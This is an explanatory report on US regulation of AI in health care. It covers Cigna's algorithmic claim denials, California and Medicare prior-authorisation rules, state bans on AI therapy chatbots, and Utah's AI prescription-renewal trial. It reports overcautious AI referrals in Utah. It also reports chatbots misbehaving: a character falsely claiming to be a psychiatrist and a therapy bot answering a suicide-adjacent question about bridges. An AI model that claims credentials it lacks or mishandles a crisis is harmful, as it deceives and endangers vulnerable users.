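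This was a ruling on whether the case could continue, so Drozd had to assume that the allegations were true. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) explains that the judge also dismissed the claims for the unpaid benefits because the patients had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to the money. Three of the six patients could not challenge PxDx because a Cigna medical officer gave evidence that the system had not handled their claims, and they had no evidence to rebut this. Patients evidently find it hard to tell from a denial whether a doctor considered their case.

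In August 2026, the two sides' lawyers filed a *Joint Stipulation* (2026) about the lawsuit's timetable. Cigna had handed over almost 2.1 million pages of documents. The lawyers proposed 29 October as the date for the patients to argue that they should represent everyone in their position, and the court had set the trial for 30 November 2027. A similar case against Cigna is under way in Connecticut. Another lawsuit concerns nH Predict, an algorithm used at the insurer UnitedHealth. Potter (2026) writes in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* that this case has survived a major challenge and forced the company to turn over internal information.

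Politicians and regulators also took an interest. In a 2023 letter to Cigna, reported by ProPublica, the congresswoman Cathy McMorris Rodgers noted that appeals overturned about 80% of the prior authorisation denials that patients contested. If PxDx denials were similar, she reasoned, many people were paying for care that Cigna should have covered. But people who appeal may have unusually strong cases, so the figure may not apply to everyone else. Her inquiry does not seem to have produced a public finding.

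### What California's SB 1120 added

California already reserved denials for clinicians when Cigna was using PxDx. SB 1120, in force since 1 January 2025 according to the law firm Proskauer, added rules about software. The bill's sponsor, Sen. Josh Becker, argued in a statement from his office that an algorithm "does not fully know and understand a patient's medical history". In its analysis of the bill, *SB 1120* (2024), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection gave two more reasons: AI can reinforce human bias while seeming neutral, and people often can't follow how it reaches its conclusions.

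Under the new rules, software may not "deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity. The clinician who decides must review and consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. This second requirement seems more useful, because an insurer can always say that a doctor made the decision but would find it harder to say that the doctor considered a medical history nobody opened.

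Insurers may still use software to help with reviews. The software must consider the patient's own history and circumstances, and may not rely solely on data about groups of patients. Insurers must let the state inspect the software and must periodically check its accuracy. The most natural reading of the law is that software may approve requests, but the wording is less clear here. One sentence reserves "a determination of medical necessity" for clinicians, which seems to include approvals, but it refers back to the older rule that reserves only denials and modifications. It is also unclear whether software "delays" a request by sending it to a doctor's queue while approving others at once.

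The Department of Managed Health Care enforces the law against health plans, and the Insurance Commissioner enforces it against other health insurers. The department can fine a plan for each failure and must check compliance in its regular on-site surveys. A wilful violation by a plan is a crime.

No penalty under the software rules appears to be public yet. The department has imposed large fines for other failures, including $15 million on Anthem Blue Cross in January 2026 over its handling of patients' complaints. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the department alleged that those problems had lasted more than a decade, despite several earlier penalties.

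A later California law, SB 306 of 2025, makes insurers report statistics on prior authorisation, according to CalMatters. While SB 1120 regulates how an insurer reaches each decision, these statistics could let outsiders spot an insurer that refuses requests unusually often. The results will take time, since the department was still revising its first request for data in August 2026 (Long, *All Plan Letter*, 2026).

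Another bill, AB 682, would have come closer to measuring software's role in denials. An early draft on the legislative tracker LegiPlex would have required the department to publish how many denied claims AI had processed or reviewed at any point. The governor vetoed the final bill in October 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA AB682*.

### Medicare's trial of AI in prior authorisation

Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people, is testing a similar rule in a trial called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model, or WISeR. Traditional Medicare has rarely required advance approval, but since January 2026, patients in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington have needed it for more than a dozen procedures. Hanson (2026), in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, explains that private technology companies handle the requests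 and are encouraged to use AI, but a human clinician must review every denial.

Officials have some reason to expect savings. The Federal Register (2025) notice for the trial cites evidence that earlier, limited use of prior authorisation in Medicare helped to reduce spending significantly on the services it covered.

Under the payment rules from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, the companies earn money when they refuse a request that does not meet Medicare's criteria, provided that nobody overturns the refusal. CMS will take the payment back if a provider carries out the treatment anyway and wins an appeal, according to an article in the National Law Review. Companies therefore have a reason to avoid refusals that patients or doctors will contest, but much less reason to avoid wrong refusals that people accept. CMS also scores the quality of each company's work, but low scores cut its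 payments by only 5% to 10%, according to the EFF, a digital-rights group that sued for records about the trial.

In Texas, the clinicians seem to have changed many of the results. Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* cites a Washington Post report that about 62% of requests there were approved at first, rising to 84% after a physician reviewed the rest. Physicians therefore approved 22 of every 38 requests that failed the first stage, which they would not have done if they were signing whatever the system recommended. The first stage also seems to have delayed a lot of treatment that Medicare should cover.

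The results look worse in Washington state, where the contractor, Virtix, denied more requests than it approved in the first three months. Together with one other company, it issued more than 20,000 denials in that time. Private Medicare Advantage plans denied 12% of prior authorisation requests in 2025, according to KFF figures in Becker's Payer Issues' *Where prior authorization stands*. One would expect a higher rate in WISeR, because officials chose its procedures on suspicion of waste, whereas the 12% average covers many kinds of care. But a rate above half is still surprising, and CMS made Virtix submit a plan to correct its performance.

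Hanson reports that between January and March, CMS wrote to four of the six contractors about backlogs, missing paperwork and questionable patterns of denials. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) describes widespread delays and reports of harm to patients. Doctors and patients interviewed for *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) called the trial "horrendous". These accounts don't show how often clinicians reviewed denials properly. In June, 31 House Democrats complained that CMS had not released comprehensive data on the trial (*31 House Democrats press CMS on Medicare prior authorization pilot*, Becker's Payer Issues).

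### How long a review takes

The longer doctors spend on each claim, the more doctors an insurer needs. The table assumes that doctors review claims for eight hours a day without breaks, and that two months contain 40 working days.

| Average time per claim | Claims per doctor per day | Doctor hours for 300,000 claims | Doctors needed to finish in two months |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.2 seconds | 24,000 | 100 | Less than 1 |
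| 1 minute | 480 | 5,000 | About 16 |
| 10 minutes | 48 | 50,000 | About 156 |

The Cigna doctor with 121,000 denials in two months would have spent about 40 hours on them at 1.2 seconds each, or an hour every working day. At one minute each, they would have taken about a year of full-time work, and at ten minutes, about ten years.

The conclusion does not depend much on the exact figure, which Cigna disputes. Even if doctors had spent ten times as long, they would have had only 12 seconds to look at a claim, check the policy and consider whether the patient was an exception.

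Ten minutes may be far too long for some claims. Anyone can quickly see that a hospital has billed twice for the same scan. Reviewing a claim for a test that helps only a few patients with a particular diagnosis could take much longer, because the doctor has to find out whether this patient is one of them.

### What could make a sign-off real

A minimum review time would be the simplest rule to enforce. Insurers can record when a doctor opens and closes a file, and Cigna already sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard of the PxDx cases they had cleared. Assuming a doctor's time costs $150 an hour, a ten-minute review would cost $25. Cigna would still have saved money on the average nerve-test denial, but not by denying a $20 claim. Muney objected that manual reviews would require many more doctors and add to the cost of medicine, but an insurer could avoid the expense of reviewing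 small claims by paying them.

Doctors can meet a minimum review time by leaving a file open while they do something else. They can also stop paying attention, as people may when an AI agent keeps asking them to approve its next action.

California already requires insurers to explain denials in writing, including the clinical reasons and the criteria they used. Specific reasons help patients find mistakes, as when Cigna's second letter to van Terheyden showed how odd the insurer's reasoning was. They also used to be decent evidence that somebody had read the file, because writing them took effort. A language model can now produce in seconds a fluent explanation that mentions the patient's history, so a regulator can no longer infer much from a well-written letter.

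The same California law also requires a denial to give the treating doctor the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible. This requirement may be harder to fake. Someone who signs 60,000 denials a month would spend 50 hours a month on the phone if 1% of them led to a five-minute call. The rule works only if doctors call and the signer has to answer personally.

Regulators can also look at how often denials are overturned when patients challenge them. California's SB 363 would have fined insurers that had at least ten independent medical reviews in a year and lost more than half of them, according to CalMatters. The regulator would also have counted cases in which an insurer reversed its denial after the patient asked for a review, since insurers could otherwise easily keep those cases off their record. The bill stalled in an Assembly committee in August 2025, according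 to LegiScan's *CA SB363*.

Most people don't appeal, so a regulator could instead have independent doctors review a random sample of all denials, including uncontested ones. A sample of 400 would normally give the overall error rate to within about five percentage points. At ten minutes each, reviewing the sample would take 67 hours, compared with 50,000 hours to review all 300,000 denials again. Of these options, this one seems to offer the most benefit for the work involved, because it measures whether patients are getting the right decision, and an insurer can't improve its result by keeping files open longer. But the audit takes place after the denials have been issued, and it helps patients outside the sample only if the regulator can make the insurer reopen their cases.

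A cap on the number of denials a doctor may sign in a day would prevent the worst abuses. A doctor who signed 480 in an eight-hour day could spend an average of at most a minute on each, so a cap at that level wouldn't guarantee a proper review. A much lower cap would force insurers either to hire more doctors, which would probably raise premiums, or to pay more claims without questioning them. It could also delay decisions for patients waiting for treatment, unless software could approve the easy requests without a doctor.

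Insurers could get around all of these rules by relabelling refusals. California's reservation covers refusals for lack of medical necessity, so an insurer can refuse for another reason without involving a clinician. One of the patients who sued Cigna had received a refusal because a procedure code was "missing or invalid". That refusal may have been correct, but an insurer under pressure to reduce its medical denials could become stricter about paperwork. WISeR has a similar category for dismissed requests. In their June letter, published by Rep. DelBene's office (2026), the House Democrats asked CMS for the number of requests contractors had dismissed, separately from those they had denied, and the five most common reasons.

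## State bans on AI therapy

California lets insurers use software to help review a claim, but only a clinician can refuse it. Some states have reserved a whole service for humans. Illinois and Nevada passed laws in 2025 that do this for therapy, and by November 2026 Ruder (2026), in *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots*, had counted five more states: Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. California's legislature passed a similar bill, but the governor vetoed it that September.

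State bans on AI therapy differ greatly, which a single count of them doesn't show. Whether a service violates Illinois's law depends mainly on who conducts the therapy, while under Nevada's law it depends on what the company built its software to do and how the company describes it.

### What Illinois reserved

Illinois's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* took effect on 1 August 2025, according to the Illinois General Assembly's official record of *HB1806* (2025). Its central rule is that nobody may provide, advertise or offer therapy to the public in the state, including through "Internet-based artificial intelligence", unless a licensed professional conducts it. The rule applies to whoever offers the service, so a person who confides in a chatbot does nothing unlawful.

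The act defines therapy as services provided "to diagnose, treat, or improve" someone's mental or behavioural health. This is much wider than Ontario's psychotherapy definition, which covers only serious disorders. An inspector in Illinois doesn't have to find out how ill a client was, but the word "improve" could include a meditation class. The act's scope therefore depends heavily on its exceptions for religious counselling, peer support from people who have had similar problems, and public self-help materials that "do not purport to offer therapy".

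The list of licensed professionals includes psychologists, social workers, counsellors and psychiatric nurses, but expressly excludes physicians. Read literally, the central rule would stop psychiatrists from offering psychotherapy, which the legislature is very unlikely to have intended. It probably wanted to leave doctors' use of AI to other laws. If so, psychologists and psychiatrists may have to follow different rules about the same software.

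Licensed professionals may use AI for administrative support, such as scheduling, billing and drafting messages about appointments. They may also use it for what the act calls supplementary support, which includes keeping therapy notes, analysing anonymised data to track clients' progress, and finding outside services for a client. They remain fully responsible for whatever the system produces. They may not allow AI to:

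- make independent therapeutic decisions;
- interact with clients in any form of therapeutic communication;
- generate recommendations or treatment plans without the professional's review and approval;
- detect emotions or mental states.

The act allows AI to write a treatment plan if a therapist approves it, but bars AI from therapeutic communication with clients even with a therapist's approval. It defines therapeutic communication broadly, as an interaction in a clinical or professional setting meant to address someone's mental, emotional or behavioural concerns. Its examples include offering "emotional support, reassurance, or empathy" to someone in distress.

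A client might message a clinic's booking software to cancel a session because she can't face getting out of bed. The software can legally offer her another appointment. But if the clinic has set it up to add that it is sorry she feels so bad and that many people get through weeks like this, the therapist may have broken the law, so a cautious clinic would make its software curt.

The ban on detecting mental states has a similar problem. Software that read clients' messages overnight and alerted the therapist to signs of suicidal thinking would be detecting a mental state, even if the therapist made every decision that followed. The act allows AI to analyse anonymised data to track progress, but an alert is useless unless the therapist knows who sent the message. The drafters may have been thinking of software that claims to read feelings from faces or voices, but their wording is much broader.

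The consent rule applies only when a therapist records or transcribes a session and uses AI for supplementary support. The client must first receive written notice that the therapist will use AI and for what purpose, and must then agree. Accepting general terms of use or closing a pop-up window does not count as consent. The client can withdraw consent later.

The Department of Financial and Professional Regulation investigates suspected violations and, after a hearing, can fine violators up to $10,000 per violation, depending on the harm and the circumstances. The act doesn't explain how to count violations, which determines whether the fine would worry a big technology company. For a company with 1,000 users in Illinois, the maximum would be $10,000 if offering the product is one violation, and $10 million if each user is a separate one.

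The act's purpose clause mentions only the protection of people seeking therapy. According to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Illinois Enacts Act Prohibiting AI Therapy* (2025), the state also wanted to protect the jobs of its mental health workers. Illinois was more open about protecting jobs than North Carolina's dental board was. This second aim doesn't make the safety argument wrong, but it means that the danger to clients can't explain every clause.

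### Nevada's rules for AI companies

WSGR's *Nevada Passes Law Limiting AI Use for Mental and Behavioral Healthcare* (2025) reports that Nevada's governor signed the state's law on 5 June 2025. The main rules took effect on 1 July. In *AI regulation in Nevada*, the state's association of social workers, NASW-NV, says it led the campaign and lists the integrity of licensed professionals among the things at risk.

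The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) places its main duties on AI providers, meaning anyone who operates or supplies an AI system. A provider may not offer people in Nevada a system that is "specifically programmed" to do what would count as professional mental health care "if provided by a natural person". This wording avoids the doubt about whether software counts as a "person" under Ontario's law. A Nevada court can ask whether a human doing what the software does would be practising a licensed profession.

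A provider also may not state or imply that its system can give professional mental health care, or knowingly program the system to make that claim. The ban covers avatars and other features presented as a therapist, counsellor, psychiatrist or doctor. It extends the protection of professional titles to software, and the same section forbids unlicensed people to call themselves therapists.

The maximum penalty is $15,000 per violation. The state health division has to sue to recover it, whereas the Illinois department can impose its own fines.

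Clinicians in Nevada have less freedom than those in Illinois. They may not use AI in connection with providing care directly to a patient, except for administrative tasks such as scheduling, billing and organising session notes, and they must check any AI-generated billing information or notes for accuracy. Illinois lets AI draft a treatment plan for a therapist to approve, but Nevada's law has no equivalent rule. A clinician who breaks these rules is guilty of unprofessional conduct and answers to a licensing board. This could be a much more serious threat to an individual therapist than a $15,000 fine is to a software company.

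The law bars public schools from using AI to do the mental health work of a school counsellor, psychologist or social worker. It also requires the state to publish advice for people who turn to AI for mental health care, including when they should see a professional instead. The legislature evidently expected people to keep using chatbots this way.

### Why California's governor refused

Senator Steve Padilla introduced California's SB 903 in January 2026. The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) lists the sponsors as associations of psychologists, family therapists and behavioural health providers, and a health workers' union. The Medical Board was neutral on the bill. According to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026), another licensing board wanted changes before it would support the bill.

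An early version closely followed the Illinois act. Both allowed only licensed professionals to offer therapy and completely banned AI from detecting emotions. The official summaries collected in CalMatters' *SB 903* (2026) show how the legislature changed the bill. In the final version, AI could make therapeutic decisions or detect mental states if a licensed professional reviewed and approved what it did. Anyone using AI to screen people for therapy, or to decide how urgently they needed it, had to tell them and get their consent. Nobody could advertise psychotherapy provided by a companion chatbot.

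The technology industry group TechNet objected that the bill would create a "clinician bottleneck" for intake and screening tools (So, 2026, *California pitches bill to block use of artificial intelligence chatbots*). LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026) records final votes for the bill of 74 to 1 in the Assembly and 40 to 0 in the Senate.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 30 September 2026. Azra Bihorac explains in the essay *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026) that Newsom thought the restrictions were too broad and objected in particular to making professionals directly approve routine screening results. He invited further work on a narrower way to preserve professional judgment.

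A clinic might ask 600 people a month to fill in a standard depression questionnaire, and software can add up the answers without error. A clinician who spent five minutes approving each result would need 50 hours a month, more than a week of work that could have gone to treating people. Most approvals would be pointless, and a clinician with hundreds to do might soon stop reading the results, as Cigna's doctors allegedly did.

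A form with a low total score can still need urgent attention, for example if the person reports thoughts of self-harm on a single question. The clinic could have the software send every such form, and no others, to a clinician. This would take far less of the clinician's time and probably catch more emergencies than a tired reviewer would, but it is safe only if somebody has thought of the right conditions in advance. A reviewer who reads the forms may notice a worrying comment that no rule covers.

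California did enact a more general reservation, AB 1979, on the same day. According to Bihorac, it bars AI from independently performing functions that the law reserves for licensed clinicians, and requires health facilities to take reasonable steps to preserve clinicians' independent judgment. The bar will be only as clear as the state's existing scope-of-practice rules, and the word "independently" leaves open how much a clinician must do.

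Newsom also vetoed AB 2575, which would have banned retaliation against clinicians who override an AI system's advice. The state's Labor Commissioner would have had to decide questions about clinical standards, which Newsom considered beyond that office's expertise. This is a reasonable objection to the choice of enforcer, but the risk of retaliation remains, and it matters for any rule requiring human approval. A therapist who rejects the software's recommendation may annoy an employer that bought the software to save money. A law that reserves the decision for the therapist does little if the therapist can safely keep their job only by accepting the recommendation.

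California chose to regulate chatbots to protect children. SB 1119, which Newsom signed on 10 September, requires operators of companion chatbots to have independent child safety audits, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). A child who suffers actual harm from a violation can sue, or a parent can sue on the child's behalf. The Illinois and Nevada acts contain no such right, so people harmed by a chatbot depend on an official to take up the case.

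### A general chatbot asked about grief

A man whose mother died in March tells a general-purpose chatbot that he can't sleep and keeps rereading her messages. The chatbot offers sympathy, explains that this is common, and suggests writing her a letter. He returns every night for a month.

A therapist might have said all of this. But the company supplies the chatbot for everything from recipes to tax questions, so it probably isn't offering a service "to diagnose, treat, or improve" mental health in Illinois. The rule against therapeutic communication doesn't cover the chatbot either, because it restricts licensed professionals. The man can therefore get this comfort from a general chatbot with no clinician involved, even though his own therapist isn't allowed to let an AI system provide it.

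Nevada's law leads to much the same result, since nobody "specifically programmed" the chatbot to provide therapy. The law is more naturally read as covering products built for mental health care. A regulator could argue that training a general model to respond well to people in distress is also specific programming, but it would be perverse to penalise a company for making its chatbot more careful with the bereaved.

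The man might also ask whether the chatbot can be his therapist. If the company knowingly programmed it to answer yes, it has broken Nevada's rule on representations. If the chatbot answers yes against its instructions, the word "knowingly" in the rule may protect the company.

### A wellness app

Another company sells an app that chats with users about their worries and leads them through exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy, a common treatment for anxiety and depression. The company never uses the word "therapy" and calls the product a wellness coach.

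The app is meant to improve mental health, so it falls within the basic Illinois definition whatever the company calls it. But the label matters a great deal for the self-help exception, which depends on what the materials "purport" to offer. The company would argue that its app is an interactive self-help book. The state could reply that the app, unlike a book, responds to what each user tells it. The act's terms "materials" and "educational resources" fit the state's argument slightly better, but it is far from clear who would win.

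Nevada's self-help exception protects advertisements and statements about self-help products that don't claim to offer professional care. It does not mention the separate ban on software specifically programmed to do a professional's work. A company that relabels its app as self-help could therefore still be selling an unlawful product if a human who led the same exercises would need a licence.

Companies responded to the laws by withdrawing their apps or changing how they described them. The Associated Press reported in September 2025 that the app Ash had stopped serving people in Illinois and was urging them to write to their legislators. Another app, Earkick, had described its chatbot as an AI counsellor, but dropped the therapeutic and medical language and began calling it a chatbot for self-care. Its users might have noticed no other change.

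Ash complained that Illinois had banned products like its own while leaving general chatbots alone. The company had an obvious interest in making this argument, but the argument fits the wording of the act. People who lose a specialised app may turn to a general chatbot that wasn't designed for therapy, see a therapist, or stop looking for help. The law's effect on safety depends heavily on how many people do each.

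### An agent that triages patients

A group of psychologists wants an AI agent to handle new patients. The agent would read each person's first message, ask follow-up questions, judge how urgent the case is and book an appointment.

In Illinois, booking the appointment is plainly administrative support. The follow-up questions are a problem because the act counts direct interaction to understand a client's thoughts or emotions as therapeutic communication. Judging urgency seems to require detecting a mental state. If the agent puts one patient ahead of another, the psychologists might also be letting it make an independent therapeutic decision.

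They could split the task so that patients answer questions on a fixed web form, ordinary software adds up the score, and the agent only fills the calendar. This might satisfy the law if a psychologist set the cut-off scores. But it would make the agent much less useful, since it could no longer ask a patient what she meant by "I won't be a burden much longer".

Nevada permits AI for scheduling but not in connection with providing care directly to a patient. The psychologists could argue that care begins at the first appointment and that triage only sets the date of that appointment. A regulator could reasonably answer that deciding whether a suicidal person waits two days or six weeks is part of the care. California's SB 903 explicitly addressed triage and would have let the agent do all of this if the patient consented and a professional approved its decisions. SB 903, which Newsom considered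 too restrictive, was therefore more permissive towards this agent than the act in force in Illinois.

In all three states, clinics face stricter rules on AI than companies that offer general chatbots, even though clinics have licensed staff, professional duties and access to patients' records. A clinic's patients may trust its software more and be more seriously ill, which would partly justify the stricter rules. It is harder to justify leaving the same patients with almost no protection when they use a general chatbot.

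### Harms, benefits and the shortage of therapists

Supporters of the bans have good reason to worry about what chatbots tell vulnerable people. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 903* (2026) warned of overreliance on "AI therapists" without clinical oversight, and of "tragic outcomes" among users of companion chatbots that purported to give therapeutic advice. In a 2025 study, Jared Moore and colleagues at Stanford tested how chatbots, including some sold for therapy, responded to messages that hinted at suicide. When one message mentioned losing a job and then asked about tall bridges in New York, a therapy chatbot called Noni answered the question about the bridges.

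Tests like this show that a product can fail badly, but they don't show how often real users come to harm, or whether the same people would have been safer without it. Newer models may also do better. Individual tragedies are similarly limited as evidence, because nobody hears about the desperate users who talked to a chatbot and came to no harm.

Michael Heinz and colleagues at Dartmouth published the best-known evidence on the other side, a randomised trial of the chatbot Therabot, in NEJM AI in March 2025. They recruited 210 adults who had significant symptoms of depression or anxiety or were at high risk of an eating disorder. They gave 106 the chatbot for four weeks and put the other 104 on a waiting list.

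Among participants with depression, symptom scores fell by an average of 6.1 points in the chatbot group and 2.6 points in the waiting-list group. Among those with anxiety, scores fell by 2.3 and 0.1 points. The differences remained four weeks after the treatment period ended. Participants used the chatbot for more than six hours on average and rated their relationship with it about as highly as patients usually rate theirs with a human therapist.

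These are substantial improvements, but it is easy to do better than a waiting list. People who know they are getting a new treatment may feel better because they expect to, and the trial can't separate that effect from the effect of what the chatbot told them. The trial also doesn't show that Therabot is as good as a therapist, since nobody was assigned to one. The researchers built Therabot for therapy, monitored its conversations and stepped in when it responded badly, so the results are weak evidence about a general chatbot that nobody is monitoring.

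For many people, though, the realistic alternative to a chatbot is a waiting list. Nearly a third of Californians live in areas with too few mental health providers, according to *California Legislature Moves to Ban Dangerous AI Therapy Bots*, from the Office of Senator Steve Padilla. Padilla's office cites the shortage as a reason people are turning to chatbots, and therefore a reason for the state to act. The shortage is also the strongest reason to be careful about a ban, as it was with the limits on nurse practitioners.

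*Nevada’s ban on AI therapists highlights regulation based on fear*, from the Reason Foundation, a think tank that generally opposes regulation, argues that Nevada may be denying its residents a safe and effective treatment before anyone has weighed the consequences. One four-week trial is not enough to establish that the treatment is safe and effective. But the criticism of a flat ban seems right, because the Illinois and Nevada laws give a product no way to earn permission, however well it performs in trials. Utah has tried licensing AI for a different medical task.

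A flat ban can also slow the research that would show whether it is needed. The Illinois act has no exception for clinical trials. An Illinois psychologist who ran a trial like Therabot's, in which researchers monitored the conversations, would still be letting AI communicate therapeutically with clients, which the act prohibits. A later Illinois bill proposed a limited exemption for genuine clinical research with safeguards. That would be a clear improvement because it would let researchers study the products without letting companies sell them.

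The evidence for strict rules on unsupervised products for people in crisis is much stronger than the evidence for forbidding therapists to use a tested chatbot under their own supervision. The Illinois act is strictest where a qualified person is already present.

### Pennsylvania's suit against Character.AI

Pennsylvania has instead used its medical licensing law, which is much older than the chatbots. It sued Character.AI, a company whose users create characters and chat with them, under that law because one character said it was a psychiatrist.

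An old licensing law has some advantages over a new ban. The legislature doesn't have to define AI therapy, and the state doesn't have to show that a conversation was meant to improve someone's mental health. A false claim to be a psychiatrist is also much easier to prove than a bad therapeutic technique, because the claim appears in the transcript.

The company can point out that its characters are fictional and that nobody prosecutes an actor for playing a doctor. The strength of this defence should depend on what the user could reasonably believe. A user who sets up a comic scene with a mad psychiatrist knows that the character is fictional, but a seriously depressed user who asks the character whether it is really qualified, and is told that it is, may not. Characters in a novel can't give that assurance because they don't answer the reader's questions.

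The state also has to show that someone the law can punish is responsible for the claim. A user may have written the character's description, and the model produced the sentence, but the company runs the service and earns money from it. Nevada's statute would require proof that the company made the claim itself or knowingly caused the system to make it. If Pennsylvania's law lets the state hold the company responsible without such proof, it could apply to more cases than Nevada's, even though Nevada's was written specifically for AI.

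Even then, the suit concerns a chatbot that claimed to be a psychiatrist. A company could comply by making its characters deny any qualifications while they continued to discuss users' symptoms and suggest treatments. To stop that, Pennsylvania would have to show that the conversation itself was the practice of medicine.

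## Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals

Illinois and Nevada have barred AI systems from providing therapy, but Utah has allowed AI to do a different reserved task, renewing prescriptions. When a prescription runs out, a licensed professional normally has to authorise more of the medicine. In January 2026, Utah announced that an AI system from the company Doctronic would do this for people with long-term conditions. Doctors would check every decision at first and only a sample later.

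### The agreement

Utah calls its method a regulatory sandbox, in which officials agree to relax particular rules for one company, for a limited time and under supervision. The legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 to make these agreements. The Office needs the consent of the agency that regulates the field, in this case the Division of Professional Licensing.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) contains the terms. Despite the title, all the parties had signed it by 24 October 2025. The Division promised not to act against Doctronic for unlicensed practice when its system renewed prescriptions as agreed. This promise is not a licence, and other companies remain bound by the old rule. Federal law still applies, and injured patients can still sue.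 Either the Office or Doctronic could end the 12-month agreement at any time, for any reason. In its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the Office says it must decide whether to continue past October 2026, but doesn't record whether it did.

The Division also promised not to discipline a doctor who relies on the system and whose only part in a renewal is "being the named prescriber". Every renewal carries a doctor's name, so in the later phases a patient could receive a prescription in the name of a doctor who has never seen the request. Elsewhere this would be a nominal sign-off, like the stamp at the Toronto clinic, though Utah has at least agreed to it openly. The Office also claims that the licensing standards for the responsible doctors are "untouched", which is hard to reconcile with the Division's promise.

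### From request to pharmacy

A woman renewing her lisinopril for high blood pressure first proves her identity and photographs the label on her pill bottle. The system checks Surescripts, a national prescription database, for anything more recent. It then asks what she takes the drug for and whether it is working. It also asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, laboratory tests and changes in her health. If clinical guidelines support a renewal, the system can authorise 30, 60 or 90 days' supply and send the order to her pharmacy, marked as coming from AI. It may not start a new medicine or change a dose, and she can have only a limited number of renewals before she must see a clinician.

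The system must pass her to a doctor if:

- her case is complex or falls outside the guidelines;
- her answers conflict with other information;
- the database shows a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule;
- her condition suggests that the medicine may be causing complications.

She or her pharmacist can also ask for a doctor. If the system can't match her to the prescription, it turns her away with only an email address for technical support.

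The agreement lists 192 medicines, including statins, antidepressants, contraceptives and vitamins, and excludes controlled substances, such as opioids. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) of 6 May, the Office says the list also leaves out injectable drugs, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. The last exclusion is not strict, because the list includes the diabetes drug metformin, which the memo gives as an example of a drug for which kidney test results matter.

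The Office has since removed flecainide, for irregular heartbeats, and butalbital, a headache drug. The memo also proposed that the system ask patients on blood thinners about bleeding before each renewal, and that these patients see a doctor after about 90 days. The Office does not mention either safeguard in its public list of changes to the contract.

### How much doctors check

The agreement reduces doctors' review in three phases:

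- For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews each renewal before the pharmacy receives it.
- For the next 1,000 patients, the system sends renewals directly to the pharmacy, and a doctor reviews every one afterwards.
- After that, doctors review 5% to 10% of renewals each month, with a quarterly analysis of the cases the system passed to doctors.

The Office later tightened the first phase. Each group of medicines must now reach 250 prescriptions separately, and the Office must approve the move to phase two. This is a clear improvement, because 250 safe renewals of allergy tablets are little evidence that the AI can safely renew blood thinners.

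These samples are still small for finding rare mistakes. If the system made a dangerous error in one renewal out of 1,000, the chance of at least one such error would be about 22% among 250 renewals and 71% among 1,250. The reviewing doctor would also have to notice the error after approving a long run of renewals with nothing wrong.

### Insurance and reporting

The signed agreement has no insurance clause. The Office now requires companies either to carry malpractice insurance that covers AI or to insure themselves. A self-insured company pays claims out of its own funds, so self-insurance protects patients only while the company has the money.

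Doctronic's terms of service stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped each claim at $200 or six months' fees, whichever was greater. In its May memo, the Office proposed removing the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals. The Office now says it bans companies in the sandbox from broadly disclaiming liability for medical harm.

Every month, Doctronic must report how many requests its system accepted and refused, how often doctors agreed, and what users complained about. It must also report any harm from a renewal "of which Participant becomes aware". But a patient who bled internally after a renewal would probably go to a hospital, not to Doctronic. The patient's regular doctor might not connect the bleeding to the renewal. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that Doctronic does not alert these doctors to renewals, although it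 sends the information to Surescripts, where the doctors' record systems can retrieve it.

### The results so far

In May 2026, the state published results from the trial's first five months. All but the last row of figures below come from Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, which describes the sample as small. The last row comes from the Office's status update on the *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, written about three months after the launch.

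| Result | Figure | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Requests the system recommended renewing | 72% | Doctronic |
| Recommended renewals that the first doctor accepted | 91% | Doctronic's doctors |
| Recommended renewals that the first or second doctor accepted | 97% | Doctronic's doctors |
| Requests the system did not recommend renewing | 28% | Doctronic |
| Clinical referrals that doctors considered appropriate | 69% | Doctronic's doctors |
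| Clinical referrals that doctors considered overly cautious | 31% | Doctronic's doctors |
| Serious safety incidents | None reported | Doctronic and the public, reporting to the state |

The 97% agreement rate is weaker evidence than it looks, because a second doctor reviewed a renewal only when the first had asked for more information. This step could raise the rate but never lower it. A fairer check would also have given the second doctor some of the renewals that the first had accepted. Both doctors relied on the information the system had collected, so if it had not asked about a new symptom, they might not have known about it.

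Doctronic used a published risk scale to rate the cases in which its system and the doctors disagreed, and it rated none above "minor-to-moderate risk". The Office had no robust evidence of benefits at that stage, only anecdotes about convenience, round-the-clock service and help in several languages. It has begun an independent review, but no results appear to be public.

Doctronic also cites its own scientists' study of 500 urgent-care consultations. Its system's main diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of them, and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. The study tested diagnosis in people who had just fallen ill, so it is weak evidence about whether someone should stay on a drug for another 90 days.

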